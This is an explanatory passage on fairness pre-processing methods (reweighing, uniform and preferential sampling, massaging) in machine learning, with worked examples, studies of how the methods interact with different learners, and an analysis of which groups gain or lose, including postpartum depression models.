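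The shift does not depend on the features x, so everyone in a group moves by the same amount and the order within the group stays the same. Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2026), in *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification*, prove the corresponding result for data in which one label is rare, where changing the shares of the two labels adds a constant to the log-odds and leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. In their simulation, reweighting the loss of a logistic regression gave nearly the same predictions as changing only the constant term of the original model. Reweighing for fairness adds a different constant in each group, so people change places only with members of the other group. In a logistic regression that meets the conditions above, only the constant term and the coefficient of S change.

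For the ten applicants, reweighing multiplies men's odds by 0.75/2 = 0.375 and women's by 1.5/0.67 = 2.25. Suppose a model accepts every applicant whose probability is at least 50%, or odds of at least 1. After reweighing, a man needs original odds of at least 1/0.375 = 2.67, or a probability of 73%. A woman needs original odds of at least 1/2.25 = 0.44, or a probability of 31%. For an ideal model that knows S, reweighing is therefore equivalent to using separate cut-offs for men and women.

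Kamiran and Calders require that the model not use S, so it cannot adjust the odds separately for each group. Reweighing instead multiplies the odds of a favourable outcome for people with features x by the ratio of the average weight of the favourable records with those features to that of the unfavourable ones. Among the healthcare applicants, the two successful ones have an average weight of 1.125 and the rejected one has a weight of 2. The odds are therefore multiplied by 0.56, and the acceptance rate for healthcare jobs falls from 67% to 53% for both sexes.

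The proxies determine how much of the group's shift a person receives. If the features completely reveal someone's sex, that person receives the full factor for that sex. If the features carry no information about sex among people with the same label, both average weights equal one and the predictions do not change. Deleting proxies before reweighing therefore weakens both the discrimination and the correction.

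The size of the shift also depends on the size of the group. The overall rate is an average over everyone, so it is closer to the rate of a large group than to that of a small one. Ionescu and colleagues simulated pairs of groups in which 13.5% of one and 10% of the other, or 10% and 7%, had the outcome being predicted. The log-odds of the group with the higher rate fell by 0.26 when it made up 20% of the population, by 0.16 to 0.18 when it made up half, and by 0.07 when it made up 80%. A fall of 0.26 lowers a probability of 50% to just under 44%. The larger shift for small groups is also why most of the additional errors occur in a small group with a high base rate.

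### Uniform sampling

Some learners have no way to take weights into account. For these, Kamiran and Calders propose changing the number of records in each combination of group and label until it matches the expected count. They illustrate this with 40 records, 20 from each group:

| Group and label | Actual records | Records after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Deprived, favourable | 8 | 10 |
| Deprived, unfavourable | 12 | 10 |
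| Favoured, favourable | 12 | 10 |
| Favoured, unfavourable | 8 | 10 |

The favourable rate was 60% in the favoured group and 40% in the deprived group, and afterwards it is 50% in both.

Uniform sampling fills each of the four sets by drawing records at random, and it can draw the same record more than once. Even a set that grows can therefore lose some of its members. Drawing 10 records from 8 leaves out about 2 of the 8 on average, and drawing 10 from 12 leaves out about 5. About 14 of the 40 people would be missing from the new training data, although matching the expected counts requires removing only four. A second run with a different random seed would leave out different people and could produce a different model.

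*Misaligned by Design* (2025) likewise criticizes resampling in general for losing data by leaving out some observations, and for adding redundancy and randomness by drawing others repeatedly. These problems matter most when one of the four sets is small. For example, only one of the ten applicants is a rejected man, and uniform sampling includes him twice.

### Preferential sampling and massaging

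Preferential sampling chooses which records to duplicate and delete. Kamiran and Calders start from the assumption that discrimination mostly affects borderline cases, because a prejudiced employer is more likely to reject a woman whose application could have gone either way than to turn down an outstanding one. The method has these steps:

1. Train a ranker, a model that gives each person a probability of the favourable label, on the original data.
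2. In the deprived group, delete the rejected people with the highest probabilities and duplicate the successful people with the lowest.
3. In the favoured group, delete the successful people with the lowest probabilities and duplicate the rejected people with the highest.
4. Stop when each set has its expected size, and train the final model.

After duplicating a record, the method moves both copies to the end of the queue so it does not copy the same person repeatedly while others are waiting. In the 40-record example, it deletes four records and duplicates four, so 36 of the 40 people remain.

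Kamiran and Calders also list the probabilities that a naive Bayes ranker gives the ten applicants. Based on these probabilities, preferential sampling would delete the successful man with the lowest probability (69%) and the rejected woman with the highest (40%). It would duplicate the one rejected man and the successful woman with the lower probability (76%).

Reweighing and uniform sampling treat everyone with the same group and label alike, so they do not systematically change the distribution of features among these people. Preferential sampling does, because it removes the weakest successful men and the strongest rejected women. It therefore does not shift the log-odds by a constant, and it can change the ranking of people within a group. Similarly, Guéneau and colleagues found in their work on rare labels that uniform rebalancing could not improve the ranking, whereas adding new points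 in selected places could. In their simulations, this worked better than standard methods close to the boundary between the classes. However, they measured how well a model detects rare cases, not how equally it treats groups.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Preferential Sampling* warns that a model may overfit to borderline records that appear several times, learning the peculiarities of a few people instead of a general pattern. Deleting records from the larger groups may also remove useful information.

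Massaging, the most intrusive of Kamiran and Calders' methods, uses the same ranking to change labels. It relabels the highest-ranked rejected members of the deprived group as successful and an equal number of the lowest-ranked successful members of the favoured group as rejected. The number of pairs needed is the discrimination score times n_d·n_f/n, where n_d and n_f are the sizes of the deprived and favoured groups and n is their total. For the ten applicants, this is 0.40 × 5 × 5/10 = 1. Massaging relabels the woman with a probability of 40% as successful and the man with 69% as rejected, so three of five succeed in each group. For the full Census Income dataset, the formula gives about 2,100 pairs, so about 4,200 people would have a false income label in the training data.

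The ranker learns from the labels that the developer distrusts, which can introduce a different bias. Among the ten applicants, it gives the rejected native woman, who finished high school, a 40% probability of a favourable label, and the two rejected non-native women, who have university degrees, 2% each. Massaging therefore promotes the native woman and demotes a non-native man. After that swap, all six natives have a favourable label and all four non-natives have an unfavourable one. Preferential sampling with the same ranking produces the same complete separation. This invented example cannot show how often this happens, but a developer can easily check for it by calculating the score for every sensitive attribute after changing the data.

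### Weighting compared with resampling

For a learner that minimises the total loss over all its training data, giving a record a weight of 2 has the same effect as including it twice. If the weights are fractions, the developer can multiply them all by a number that turns them into whole numbers of copies. Multiplying the weights of the ten applicants by 12 gives 9 copies of each successful man, 24 of the rejected man, 18 of each successful woman and 8 of each rejected woman. A learner that minimises average loss will find the same best model with these 120 records as with the ten weighted ones.

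Uniform sampling reproduces the weights only on average, because it draws records at random. Resampling can also differ from reweighing when a learner's settings specify a number of records. For example, a classifier that uses the seven nearest neighbours may end up using seven copies of the same person's record.

Reweighing and resampling also differ when the learner uses stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. At each step, the learner draws one record or a small batch at random and moves the parameters a short distance in the direction that reduces the loss on it. The learning rate sets the length of the step. A weight of 6 makes the step six times as long whenever the record comes up, while resampling makes the record come up six times as often, with steps of normal length.

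An, Ying and Zhu (2020) showed in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* that the choice between weighting and resampling can change the result. Suppose a group makes up a share a of the intended population but a share f of the data. Weighting multiplies the group's loss by a/f, while resampling draws the group with probability a. Both methods give the same expected gradient step, but the variance differs. The group's contribution to the average squared step is proportional to a²/f with weighting and to a with resampling, so weighting makes it a/f times as large. The same reasoning applies to reweighing for fairness, where a is the expected share of each combination of group and label, and f is its observed share.

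In their simplest example, a model has one parameter θ, and its loss has two valleys, at θ = −1 and θ = 1. The first group's records pull θ towards −1 when θ is negative, and the second group's records pull it towards 1 when θ is positive. The second group makes up 60% of the population, so the valley at 1 is deeper and is the correct solution. But that group provides only 10% of the data, so each of its records gets a weight of 6 (60% divided by 10%).

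Suppose that θ is near 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. With resampling, 60% of the steps use a record from the second group, and each of these halves the distance to 1. With weighting, only 10% of the steps use such a record, but each moves θ by three times its distance from 1, so it lands on the other side of 1, twice as far away. From 1.1, θ jumps to 0.8, then to 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and finally −2.2. It is then in the wrong valley, where the first group's small weight of 0.44 makes the steps short enough for θ to settle at −1.

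Under An and colleagues' stability conditions, the valley at 1 is stable only for learning rates up to 1/3 with weighting, but up to 2 with resampling. A lower learning rate does not always solve the problem. In another example with the same shares and a learning rate of 0.12, θ started at 0.9 and moved to −1 with weighting but stayed near 1 with resampling.

An and colleagues also trained small neural networks on real data. In one experiment, the networks predicted which bank customers would open a term deposit, using 4,640 records of customers who did and 36,548 of customers who did not. Performance was measured as the probability that a network ranks a random customer who opened a deposit above a random customer who did not. Over ten runs, this averaged 0.928 without correction, 0.931 with weighting and 0.952 with resampling. Each network went through its training data five times, and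 duplicating the rarer records until the two labels are equally common makes the dataset about 1.8 times as large. The network trained with resampling therefore probably took more training steps, which may explain part of its advantage.

Weights in fairness problems are often smaller than in these examples, and the largest weight for Census Income is about 2.2. Learners that do not rely on random steps, such as decision trees, avoid the problem. It becomes more serious when favourable labels are very rare in the deprived group. If 20% of all applicants succeed but only 1% of the deprived group do, each successful member of that group has a weight of 20. A neural network then learns about these people from a few very large steps, so resampling or a lower learning rate is likely to be safer.

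## How well reweighing works with different learning algorithms

Kamiran and Calders conclude that their methods "can be combined with any classifier". This could mean that developers can train any learner on the processed data, or that doing so will make any learner's predictions less discriminatory. Kamiran and Calders mainly argue for the first claim, contrasting their methods with two in-processing methods, one of which works only with decision trees and the other only with naive Bayes. They are more cautious about the size of the benefit, adding in the next sentence that pre-processing is more effective with some learners than with others.

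### What a learner must accept

The weight formula needs the group and the label of every training record. A record with no value for S cannot be given a weight, so the developer has to drop it, estimate the person's group or treat "unknown" as a separate group. She must also be able to train the model herself, so she cannot use reweighing on a finished model from a supplier. The learner has to accept either weights or duplicated records.

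Almost any learner can train on duplicated records, but only some accept weights. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, weights are an optional input called sample_weight. The release notes in scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* refer to "all estimators that support the parameter", which implies that some do not. If a developer's code drops the weights without an error, the learner trains on the original data. The score in the weighted data is still zero, so only a check of the model's predictions would reveal the mistake.

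In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) examined the online documentation of 20 fairness methods in five toolkits. They judged that only a reader with advanced knowledge of the field could work out which models are compatible with AIF360's version of reweighing. They found no information on whether the method guarantees any level of fairness.

### Models that learn from examples in context

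Tabular foundation models are neural networks that developers train once, on many simulated tables. To predict a record in a new table, the model reads it together with the table's labelled records, without changing its parameters. *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recent such model, TabPFN-3.5, outperforms carefully tuned conventional learners overall on a standard benchmark. But TabPFN-3.5 cannot use weights on the labelled records, so reweighing has no effect on it.

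Xia and colleagues added weights by changing the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each labelled record contributes to a prediction. The mechanism gives every record a similarity score and divides it by the sum of all the scores, so two records with scores of 3 and 1 contribute 75% and 25%. Xia and colleagues multiplied each score by the record's weight before the division. If the first record has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 2, the scores become 3 and 2, and the contributions become 60% and 40%.

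They then trained the modified model, WeightedPFN, for about half an hour on 12,800 simulated datasets. On real datasets from which they had removed values, WeightedPFN did better than TabPFN-3.5 when the probability of removal depended on the label, and slightly worse when it depended only on the features or was the same for every record. Reweighing also uses weights that depend on the label, so WeightedPFN may work well with it, but Xia and colleagues tested the model on missing data and the choice of treatments, not on fairness. TabPFN's developers have added an experimental way to enter weights, but no model they had released by mid-November 2026 supported it.

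Resampling can avoid this problem. If the developer copies the second record in the example instead of weighting it, the three scores are 3, 1 and 1, and the two copies together contribute 40%. In a single attention step, copying the record therefore has the same effect as giving it a weight of 2. A complete model has many such steps, and its original training data may have contained few duplicates, so its response to resampled data is harder to predict.

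*Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) pre-processes the labelled records and leaves the model unchanged. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) instead builds fairness into the model's original training. It argues that the classical methods typically assume developers can access the model for their task, retrain it or recalibrate its outputs.

### Kamiran and Calders' experiments

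Kamiran and Calders tested how much their methods reduce discrimination by combining five versions of pre-processing with five learners. The versions were reweighing, uniform sampling, preferential sampling, and massaging with two different rankers. The learners were naive Bayes, a decision tree, and nearest-neighbour classifiers that used one, three or seven neighbours, so the experiment covers three types of learner. Kamiran and Calders write that other learners, including AdaBoost (which combines many simple models), gave similar results, but they give no figures for them.

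They used ten-fold cross-validation. They split the data into ten parts and, for each part, trained a model on the other nine and tested it on that part. They processed the training parts but left the test part unaltered. All learners ran with default settings.

On Census Income, preferential sampling lowered the seven-neighbour classifier's discrimination score from 17.93 points to 0.11. The remaining gap corresponds to about 18 of the 16,192 women. The decision tree's score fell from 16.48 to 3.32, and its accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%. The seven-neighbour classifier could not use sex for prediction, whereas Kamiran and Calders report the tree's result alongside an experiment in which the model could. This difference probably matters little, because they found very similar results whether or not the model could use sex.

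The tree's loss of 1.75 percentage points is modest for such a large reduction. For comparison, Kamiran and Calders calculate the expected loss if someone changes randomly chosen predictions in each group while keeping the overall share of favourable predictions the same. For a classifier with accuracy a, this loss is

2(2a − 1) × (n_d/n) × (n_f/n) × reduction in the score

For the tree, it comes to 2 × 0.721 × 0.332 × 0.668 × 13.16, or about 4.2 percentage points. Preferential sampling lowered accuracy by less than half as much, probably because it mainly affects borderline cases, where the original prediction was often wrong.

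Kamiran and Calders show the scores for plain reweighing only in graphs. They describe reweighing and uniform sampling as reasonable but less effective than massaging, and note that reweighing keeps accuracy high. Massaging and preferential sampling gave the best combinations of low discrimination and high accuracy. One likely reason is that, unlike reweighing, they concentrate their changes on borderline cases. The paper's best-known figures are therefore for preferential sampling, and developers should not expect the same results from reweighing.

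### Stable and unstable learners

A learner is unstable if small changes in the training data can greatly change its predictions, as with decision trees. Kamiran and Calders noticed that massaging, which changes some training labels, seemed to lower both discrimination and accuracy more with unstable learners than with stable ones such as naive Bayes. This makes sense, because if noise in the labels has little effect on a learner, deliberate changes to them will also have little effect.

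They tested the idea with nearest-neighbour classifiers, which become more stable as the number of neighbours, k, increases. They massaged the Census Income data using a naive Bayes ranker and tried every odd k from 1 to 19. The remaining discrimination and the accuracy both rose with k, but discrimination stayed below 4 points.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose that massaging raises the share of favourable labels from 10% to 30% among the training records most similar to a certain group of women, and that these labels are randomly distributed. With k = 1, each woman receives the label of the single most similar record, so the share of favourable predictions for the group also rises from 10% to 30%. With k = 19, a favourable prediction requires at least ten favourable labels among the 19 neighbours. The probability of this rises from almost zero to only 3%, so the majority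 vote removes most of the correction.

Kamiran and Calders recommend an unstable learner if low discrimination is the priority and a stable one if accuracy matters more. But the experiment tested only massaging, with one type of learner on one dataset. Their results for preferential sampling don't fit the recommendation well, since the seven-neighbour classifier had less discrimination than the decision tree. This may be because preferential sampling duplicates borderline records, and a nearest-neighbour classifier counts each copy as another vote. How a learner responds may depend as much on how the data were changed as on its general stability.

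Instability also has a drawback, because an unstable learner's predictions can change noticeably when the developer retrains it on slightly different data. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, warns that classifier stability can be a problem with reweighing in particular and advises researchers to check it.

### Comparisons of logistic regression and random forests

Later studies have mostly tested reweighing with logistic regression and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Badran, Côté and colleagues (2022), in *Can Ensembling Pre-processing Algorithms Lead to Better Machine Learning Fairness?*, compared the two on three datasets, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They averaged the results over ten random splits into 70% training and 30% test data. Their measure is the lower of the two sexes' selection rates divided by the higher,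 so 1 means equal rates:

| Dataset | Random forest | Random forest, reweighed | Logistic regression | Logistic regression, reweighed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.821 | 0.873 | 0.860 | 0.942 |
| COMPAS | 0.749 | 0.900 | 0.690 | 0.863 |
| Census Income | 0.000 | 0.732 | 0.000 | 0.686 |

The ratio rose in all six cases, but on German Credit the improvement was statistically significant only for logistic regression. Reweighing did not significantly lower the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that focuses on the favourable label.

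The zeros for Census Income mean that, before reweighing, both learners made almost no favourable predictions for one sex, presumably women. The large gains on this dataset therefore start from an extreme case. Another study of the same data, discussed below, found a ratio of 0.28 for an unweighted logistic regression. Such a large difference for the same learner must come from other choices, such as which features the researchers kept and where they set the cut-off for a favourable prediction.

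Other studies report improvements with more than one learner. *AI Fairness 360* (2018), the paper that introduced the AIF360 toolkit, tested several learners, including random forests and neural networks. Reweighing improved fairness without much loss of accuracy, but results were more mixed on the COMPAS dataset. *Bias Discovery in Machine Learning Models for Mental Health* (2022) found improvements with both logistic regression and random forests. In simulations with six learners, Ionescu and colleagues also found that error rates changed less with tree-based models than with logistic regression.

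*Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) found that different types of model responded similarly to fairness methods, although the size of the effect depended on the model and the dataset. In one example, a model that predicted reoffending had access to defendants' race. Before reweighing, race slightly raised the predicted risk for Black defendants. Afterwards, race had a larger influence and lowered their predicted risk. This offset the effects of age, sex and prior offences, which kept the same direction as before.

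### Decision trees and nearest neighbours

Hastings Blow, Qian and colleagues (2023) make the clearest claim that reweighing works better with some learners than others, in *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360*. They trained five learners on Census Income and COMPAS and concluded that reweighing worked well for decision trees but much less well for nearest neighbours. Ionescu and colleagues cite this finding as evidence that reweighing does not help every learner.

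These are the discrimination scores from the study in percentage points:

| Learner | Census Income, sex: before | After | COMPAS, race: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 36.08 | 19.10 | 15.16 | 17.69 |
| Nearest neighbours | 39.83 | 39.83 | 21.39 | 34.32 |
| Naive Bayes | 33.53 | 8.61 | 24.83 | 17.82 |
| Logistic regression | 35.80 | 7.05 | 24.94 | −5.46 |
| Random forest | 37.77 | 13.86 | 15.39 | −14.59 |

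The result for decision trees is not credible. Hastings Blow and colleagues report that reweighing raised the tree's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on favourable and unfavourable labels, from 74% to 100% on Census Income and from 66% to 100% on COMPAS. No model can predict 1994 incomes perfectly from the 14 features in Census Income. The most likely explanation is that they tested the reweighed tree on its training records, which a large tree can memorise.

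This would also explain the tree's apparent fairness. A model that makes no errors has equal error rates in both groups, and Hastings Blow and colleagues report equal error rates for the tree. Such a model's predictions match the labels, so it reproduces the gap between the groups in the labels. The tree's score for sex after reweighing is 19.10 points, close to the 19.45 that Kamiran and Calders measured in the Census Income labels.

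The nearest-neighbour result is also doubtful. On Census Income, the discrimination score, balanced accuracy and error-rate measures are identical to four decimal places before and after reweighing, so the weights may never have reached the classifier. On COMPAS, however, the gap between racial groups grew from 21 to 34 points. We would need to know how the classifier received the weights to tell whether reweighing caused this.

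With the other three learners, reweighing removed between 63% and 80% of the gap between men and women on Census Income. On COMPAS, it left most of the racial gap with naive Bayes, slightly reversed it with logistic regression, and with random forests turned a 15-point gap into one of almost equal size in the opposite direction. All three learners worked with the same balanced data, so the differences must come from how each learner used the data or from chance. Hastings Blow and colleagues give only one figure for each combination, so it is hard to tell how much is due to chance.

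Nearest-neighbour classifiers did well in Kamiran and Calders' experiments with preferential sampling and massaging, so the later result doesn't show that pre-processing in general fails with these classifiers. A developer who wants to use one should probably resample the data, or check that her software weights the neighbours' votes.

### Benchmarks that measure the data

Some benchmarks of pre-processing show little about how it works with different learners. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) introduced FairPrep, a framework built on AIF360 that evaluates data before and after training. Reweighing reduced the gap in favourable labels to zero on all three datasets, from 19.5 percentage points on Census Income, 13.5 on COMPAS and 7.5 on German Credit. The weight formula guarantees this result regardless of which learner is trained on the data.

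The paper reports results for trained models only with logistic regression on Census Income. Oldfield and colleagues varied the cut-off for a favourable prediction from 0.01 to 0.99. Across this range, most of the fairness measures stayed closer to zero with reweighing, and balanced accuracy was about the same as without it. This suggests that the benefit for logistic regression does not depend on one cut-off, but the evidence does not cover other learners.

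*Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares reweighing with two other pre-processing methods on artificial records designed to protect people's privacy. Of the three, reweighing gave the most stable and predictable improvements in fairness, but pre-processing as a whole reduced predictive performance.

### Variation between data splits and random seeds

A difference between two learners can be due to chance, because researchers usually split records into training and test data at random, and learners such as neural networks and random forests also make random choices during training. *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 comparison of fairness methods by Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues as showing that some fairness measures vary strongly with the split.

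Barrainkua and colleagues ran ten-fold cross-validation 10,000 times on German Credit, dividing the same 1,000 records differently each time. For each method, they recorded accuracy and the gap between groups in true positive rates (the share of people with a favourable label whom the model accepts). The gap varied more than accuracy did.

They also estimated the range of plausible combinations of accuracy and fairness for each method. By one of their estimates, the area containing 95% of these combinations was 0.0197 for plain logistic regression, 0.0195 with pre-processing by Kamiran and Calders' approach, and 0.0414 with a post-processing method. Pre-processing therefore did not make the results less certain, whereas post-processing more than doubled the area.

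The size of the test data explains much of the variation. If a model's selection rate is p in both groups, and the test data contain n₁ people from one group and n₂ from the other, the standard error of the discrimination score is

√[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

If a test set from German Credit has 200 men and 100 women, and the model's true acceptance rate is 70% for both groups, the standard error of the gap between their measured rates is 5.6 percentage points. About one split in three would then show a larger gap than that by chance. The gap in the labels is only 7.5 points, so a single split cannot show whether reweighing works better with one learner than with another.

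Census Income is large enough for finer comparisons. Kamiran and Calders' cross-validation produced a prediction for all 48,842 people, so with a selection rate of 20%, the standard error of a discrimination score is about 0.4 points. The seven-neighbour classifier's score of 0.11 is compatible with no discrimination, while the decision tree's 3.32 is clearly above zero. This standard error leaves out variation from training on different records, which is likely to be larger for the tree.

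Researchers now commonly average over many runs. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025), for example, applies each method 20 times to each task, with a random 70/30 split. Comparing models in pairs also helps. The mental-health study calculated the difference between the models with and without reweighing within each cross-validation fold. Both models in a pair are tested on the same records, so the effect of an unusual set of people largely cancels out.

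Repeating an experiment on different splits of the same dataset removes only some of the uncertainty, because the splits share most of their training records and their results are not independent. Every split of German Credit, for example, draws on the same 1,000 people. Barrainkua and colleagues note that the usual standard deviation from cross-validation tends to understate the uncertainty.

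## Who gains and who loses when data are reweighed

When groups have different recorded base rates, even a model that could predict every label correctly has to contradict some labels to equalize selection rates. Whether this helps or harms people depends on the size of their group and whether its labels are right.

### The price in measured accuracy

Kamiran and Calders calculated the smallest possible loss of accuracy for a perfect classifier, one that agrees with every label. To lower its discrimination score while keeping the total number of favourable predictions the same, the classifier has to accept k rejected members of the deprived group and reject k successful members of the favoured group. If the groups have n_d and n_f members and n is their total, then

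loss of accuracy = 2k/n

reduction in the score = k/n_d + k/n_f = kn/(n_d·n_f)

Dividing the loss by the reduction gives the price of each point of discrimination removed:

2 × (n_d/n) × (n_f/n)

Among the ten job applicants, each point of discrimination removed lowers accuracy by 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 points. Removing the 40 points of discrimination therefore lowers accuracy by 20 points, which matches the earlier limit of 80%.

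Closing the gap lowers accuracy less when one group is small, but it changes predictions for a larger share of that group. Suppose that one group has 100 members, the other has 900, and the gap is again 40 points. Accuracy falls by 0.18 points for each point of the gap closed, or 7.2 points in total. The classifier changes its prediction for 36 people in each group, which is 4% of the large group but 36% of the small one. If the small group had the higher base rate, those 36% lose a favourable prediction.

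Somebody has to lose only because the total number of favourable predictions is fixed. Kamiran and Calders show that if the total can change, accuracy falls least when predictions change only in the smaller group. Each point of discrimination removed then lowers accuracy by a fraction of a point equal to that group's share of the population. On Census Income, this would mean predicting a high income for about 3,150 more women and for no fewer men. Accuracy would fall by 6.4 points, compared with 8.6 when the total stays the same. Reweighing does not allow this, because its weights preserve the overall rate of favourable labels.

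These losses are measured against the recorded labels, so they may not be real. Suppose a model contradicts the labels of two of the ten applicants, a rejected woman and a successful man. Its measured accuracy is 80% whether or not those two labels are correct. If the company misjudged both people, the model is right about all ten applicants and the labels are right about only eight. If the company misjudged one of them, the model and the labels are each right about nine. If it misjudged neither, the model has made two mistakes.

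### A simulation with accurate labels

Ionescu and colleagues studied the case in which the labels are right. They simulated datasets of 10,000 people in two groups, A and B, in which some people experienced an event such as an illness. A logistic formula determined each person's risk from their group and three other features unrelated to group. Group A made up either 20% or 50% of the population, and its base rate was 7%, 10% or 13.5%, while group B's was always 10%. The researchers simulated each of these six conditions 3,000 times. Each time, they trained six learners on 7,000 people, with and without reweighing, and tested them on the other 3,000. The models flagged everyone whose predicted risk was at least 50%.

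With logistic regression, reweighing roughly halved the gap in selection rates when the groups had different base rates. The gap fell from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points when group A had the higher base rate, and from 3.8 to 1.7 when group A had the lower one. When the base rates were equal, reweighing made almost no difference.

The gap in false negative rates also narrowed, but when a minority had the higher base rate, this was mostly because detection in the minority got worse. Its false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. This rise accounted for 74% of the narrowing, and better detection in the majority accounted for the other 26%. The share due to the group with the higher base rate was 42% when the groups were the same size and 15% when that group was the majority.

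Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this kind of equality levelling down. In the simulation, however, one group's loss was matched by a gain for the other. The results imply these approximate changes in a population of 10,000 with a minority of 2,000:

| Minority's base rate | Minority: people flagged | Minority: missed cases | Majority: people flagged | Majority: missed cases |
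|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | −31 | +16 | +34 | −17 |
| 7% | +33 | −16 | −32 | +16 |

Reweighing hardly changed the total number of missed cases, but it changed whose cases the model missed. It changed about the same number of predictions in each group, but the minority had only a quarter as many people as the majority, so a larger share of its predictions changed. This matches the larger shift in log-odds described earlier.

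Base rates also affect the result. When the groups were the same size, the false negative rate of the group with the higher base rate rose by 3.6 percentage points with base rates of 13.5% and 10%, but by 5.3 points with base rates of 10% and 7%. The shift in log-odds was similar, but in the second case more of that group's true cases were close to the cut-off.

The pattern was similar for all six learners. The table shows how much reweighing changed the false negative rate, in percentage points:

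| Learner | Minority with the higher base rate | Majority with the higher base rate | Minority with the lower base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +6.1 | +2.0 | −11.2 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty | +6.2 | +2.1 | −11.5 |
| Neural network | +5.8 | +1.9 | −10.9 |
| Random forest | +5.0 | +1.4 | −7.5 |
| Decision tree | +4.5 | +2.3 | −4.3 |
| Gradient boosting | +3.9 | +1.4 | −5.4 |

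Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The tree-based learners changed less partly because their false negative rates differed less between groups to begin with.

Reweighing can make a minority worse off when there is little disparity to correct. With the decision tree, the false negative rate for a minority with the higher base rate was only 0.3 points below the majority's before reweighing, but 4.3 points above it afterwards. The minority's rate rose by 4.5 points, while the majority's did not measurably improve.

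A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have noticed none of this, because reweighing changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 points for every learner in every condition.

Ionescu and colleagues note that they tested only one reweighing method, one cut-off, two groups and a narrow range of base rates, and that they did not use real data or compare reweighing with other methods. Because the other features were unrelated to the group, the models could tell the groups apart only by the group feature. In medicine, developers often remove race from a model, so its predictions differ between groups only through proxies, and reweighing may then have different effects. The researchers also expect larger effects for people who belong to several small groups, because the weights can be more extreme.

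### Labels that undercount one group

A minority may gain from reweighing if its positive cases often go unrecorded. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) assumed that two groups have the same true base rate, but that some positive members of the disadvantaged group are labelled negative. They proved that, with enough data, suitable weights lead the learner to the classifier that is best for the true labels.

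Suppose that half of each group are strong candidates and half are weak. Two thirds of the strong candidates and one third of the weak ones are truly suitable for a job, so each group's true base rate is 50%. An employer records suitability correctly for the advantaged group but marks half of the suitable people in the disadvantaged group as unsuitable. Only a third of the disadvantaged group's strong candidates are now labelled suitable, so a model that minimises errors rejects all of those strong candidates.

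Blum and Stangl give extra weight to the disadvantaged group's positive records until the group's ratio of positive to negative labels matches the advantaged group's. In this example the weight is 3, which raises the share of positive labels to 60% among the group's strong candidates and to 37.5% among its weak ones. The model then correctly accepts the strong candidates and rejects the weak ones.

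Kamiran and Calders' formula makes a smaller correction, because it moves both groups to the overall recorded rate, which the wrong labels have lowered. If the groups are the same size, this rate is 37.5%. The weighted share of positive labels among the disadvantaged group's strong candidates is then 47%, and the model still rejects them. If the disadvantaged group makes up 20% of the data, the overall rate is 45%, the share rises to 55%, and the model accepts them. In this example, the formula works only if the disadvantaged group is less than 40% of the data. The formula shifts a small group's rate more, which helps the group if its cases are undercounted but harms it if its labels are accurate.

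Weights can also fail when some records are missing and others are mislabelled. An example from Blum and Stangl can be worked through with a group of 800 people. Of these, 200 (25%) are truly positive, but 100 of the 200 are labelled negative. Of the 600 truly negative people, 400 are missing from the data. The remaining 400 records include 100 positive labels, or 25%, which matches both the group's true base rate and the rate in the other group. The weights therefore change nothing, even though half of the truly positive people have the wrong label. Blum and Stangl prove that a learner required to have equal true positive rates in both groups would still find the best classifier if the advantaged group is large enough and the labels are not too noisy.

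The result depends on the assumption that the true base rates are equal, which cannot be confirmed from the training data. If the recorded rates are 10% and 7%, the weights are the same whether the difference is real or comes from missed cases.

### Postpartum depression with two kinds of label

Researchers have used reweighing in models that predict depression after childbirth, with opposite effects on minority women. The difference lies in the label.

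*Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models* (2021) used records of 573,634 women from Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The label was depression that clinicians had recognised. After adjustment for risk factors, White women's odds of having a positive label were 2.06 times those of Black women. A logistic regression flagged Black women at 31% of the rate for White women, and its true positive rate was 19 points lower for Black women. After reweighing, the ratio of flagging rates rose to 79%, and the true positive rate was 2 points higher for Black women. Removing race from the model was less effective, with a ratio of 61% and a 5-point gap in true positive rates.

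*Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024) covers 19,430 patients at a Los Angeles hospital that routinely screens women for depression after they give birth. The models predicted the result of the screening questionnaire, on which women from racial and ethnic minorities were more likely than non-Hispanic White women to screen positive. Without reweighing, the models' selection rate was 23.8 percentage points higher for minority women, and their false negative rate was 18.4 points lower. Reweighing reduced the gap in selection rates to 2.2 points, but the false negative rate for minority women was then 1.8 points higher than for non-Hispanic White women.

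By both measures, the predictions became more equal. But reweighing made the Medicaid model more likely to flag Black women, and the Los Angeles models less likely to flag minority women relative to White women. Wong and colleagues warn that reweighing may create new bias against minority patients. Several of these researchers later worked on the simulation, which reproduces this effect.

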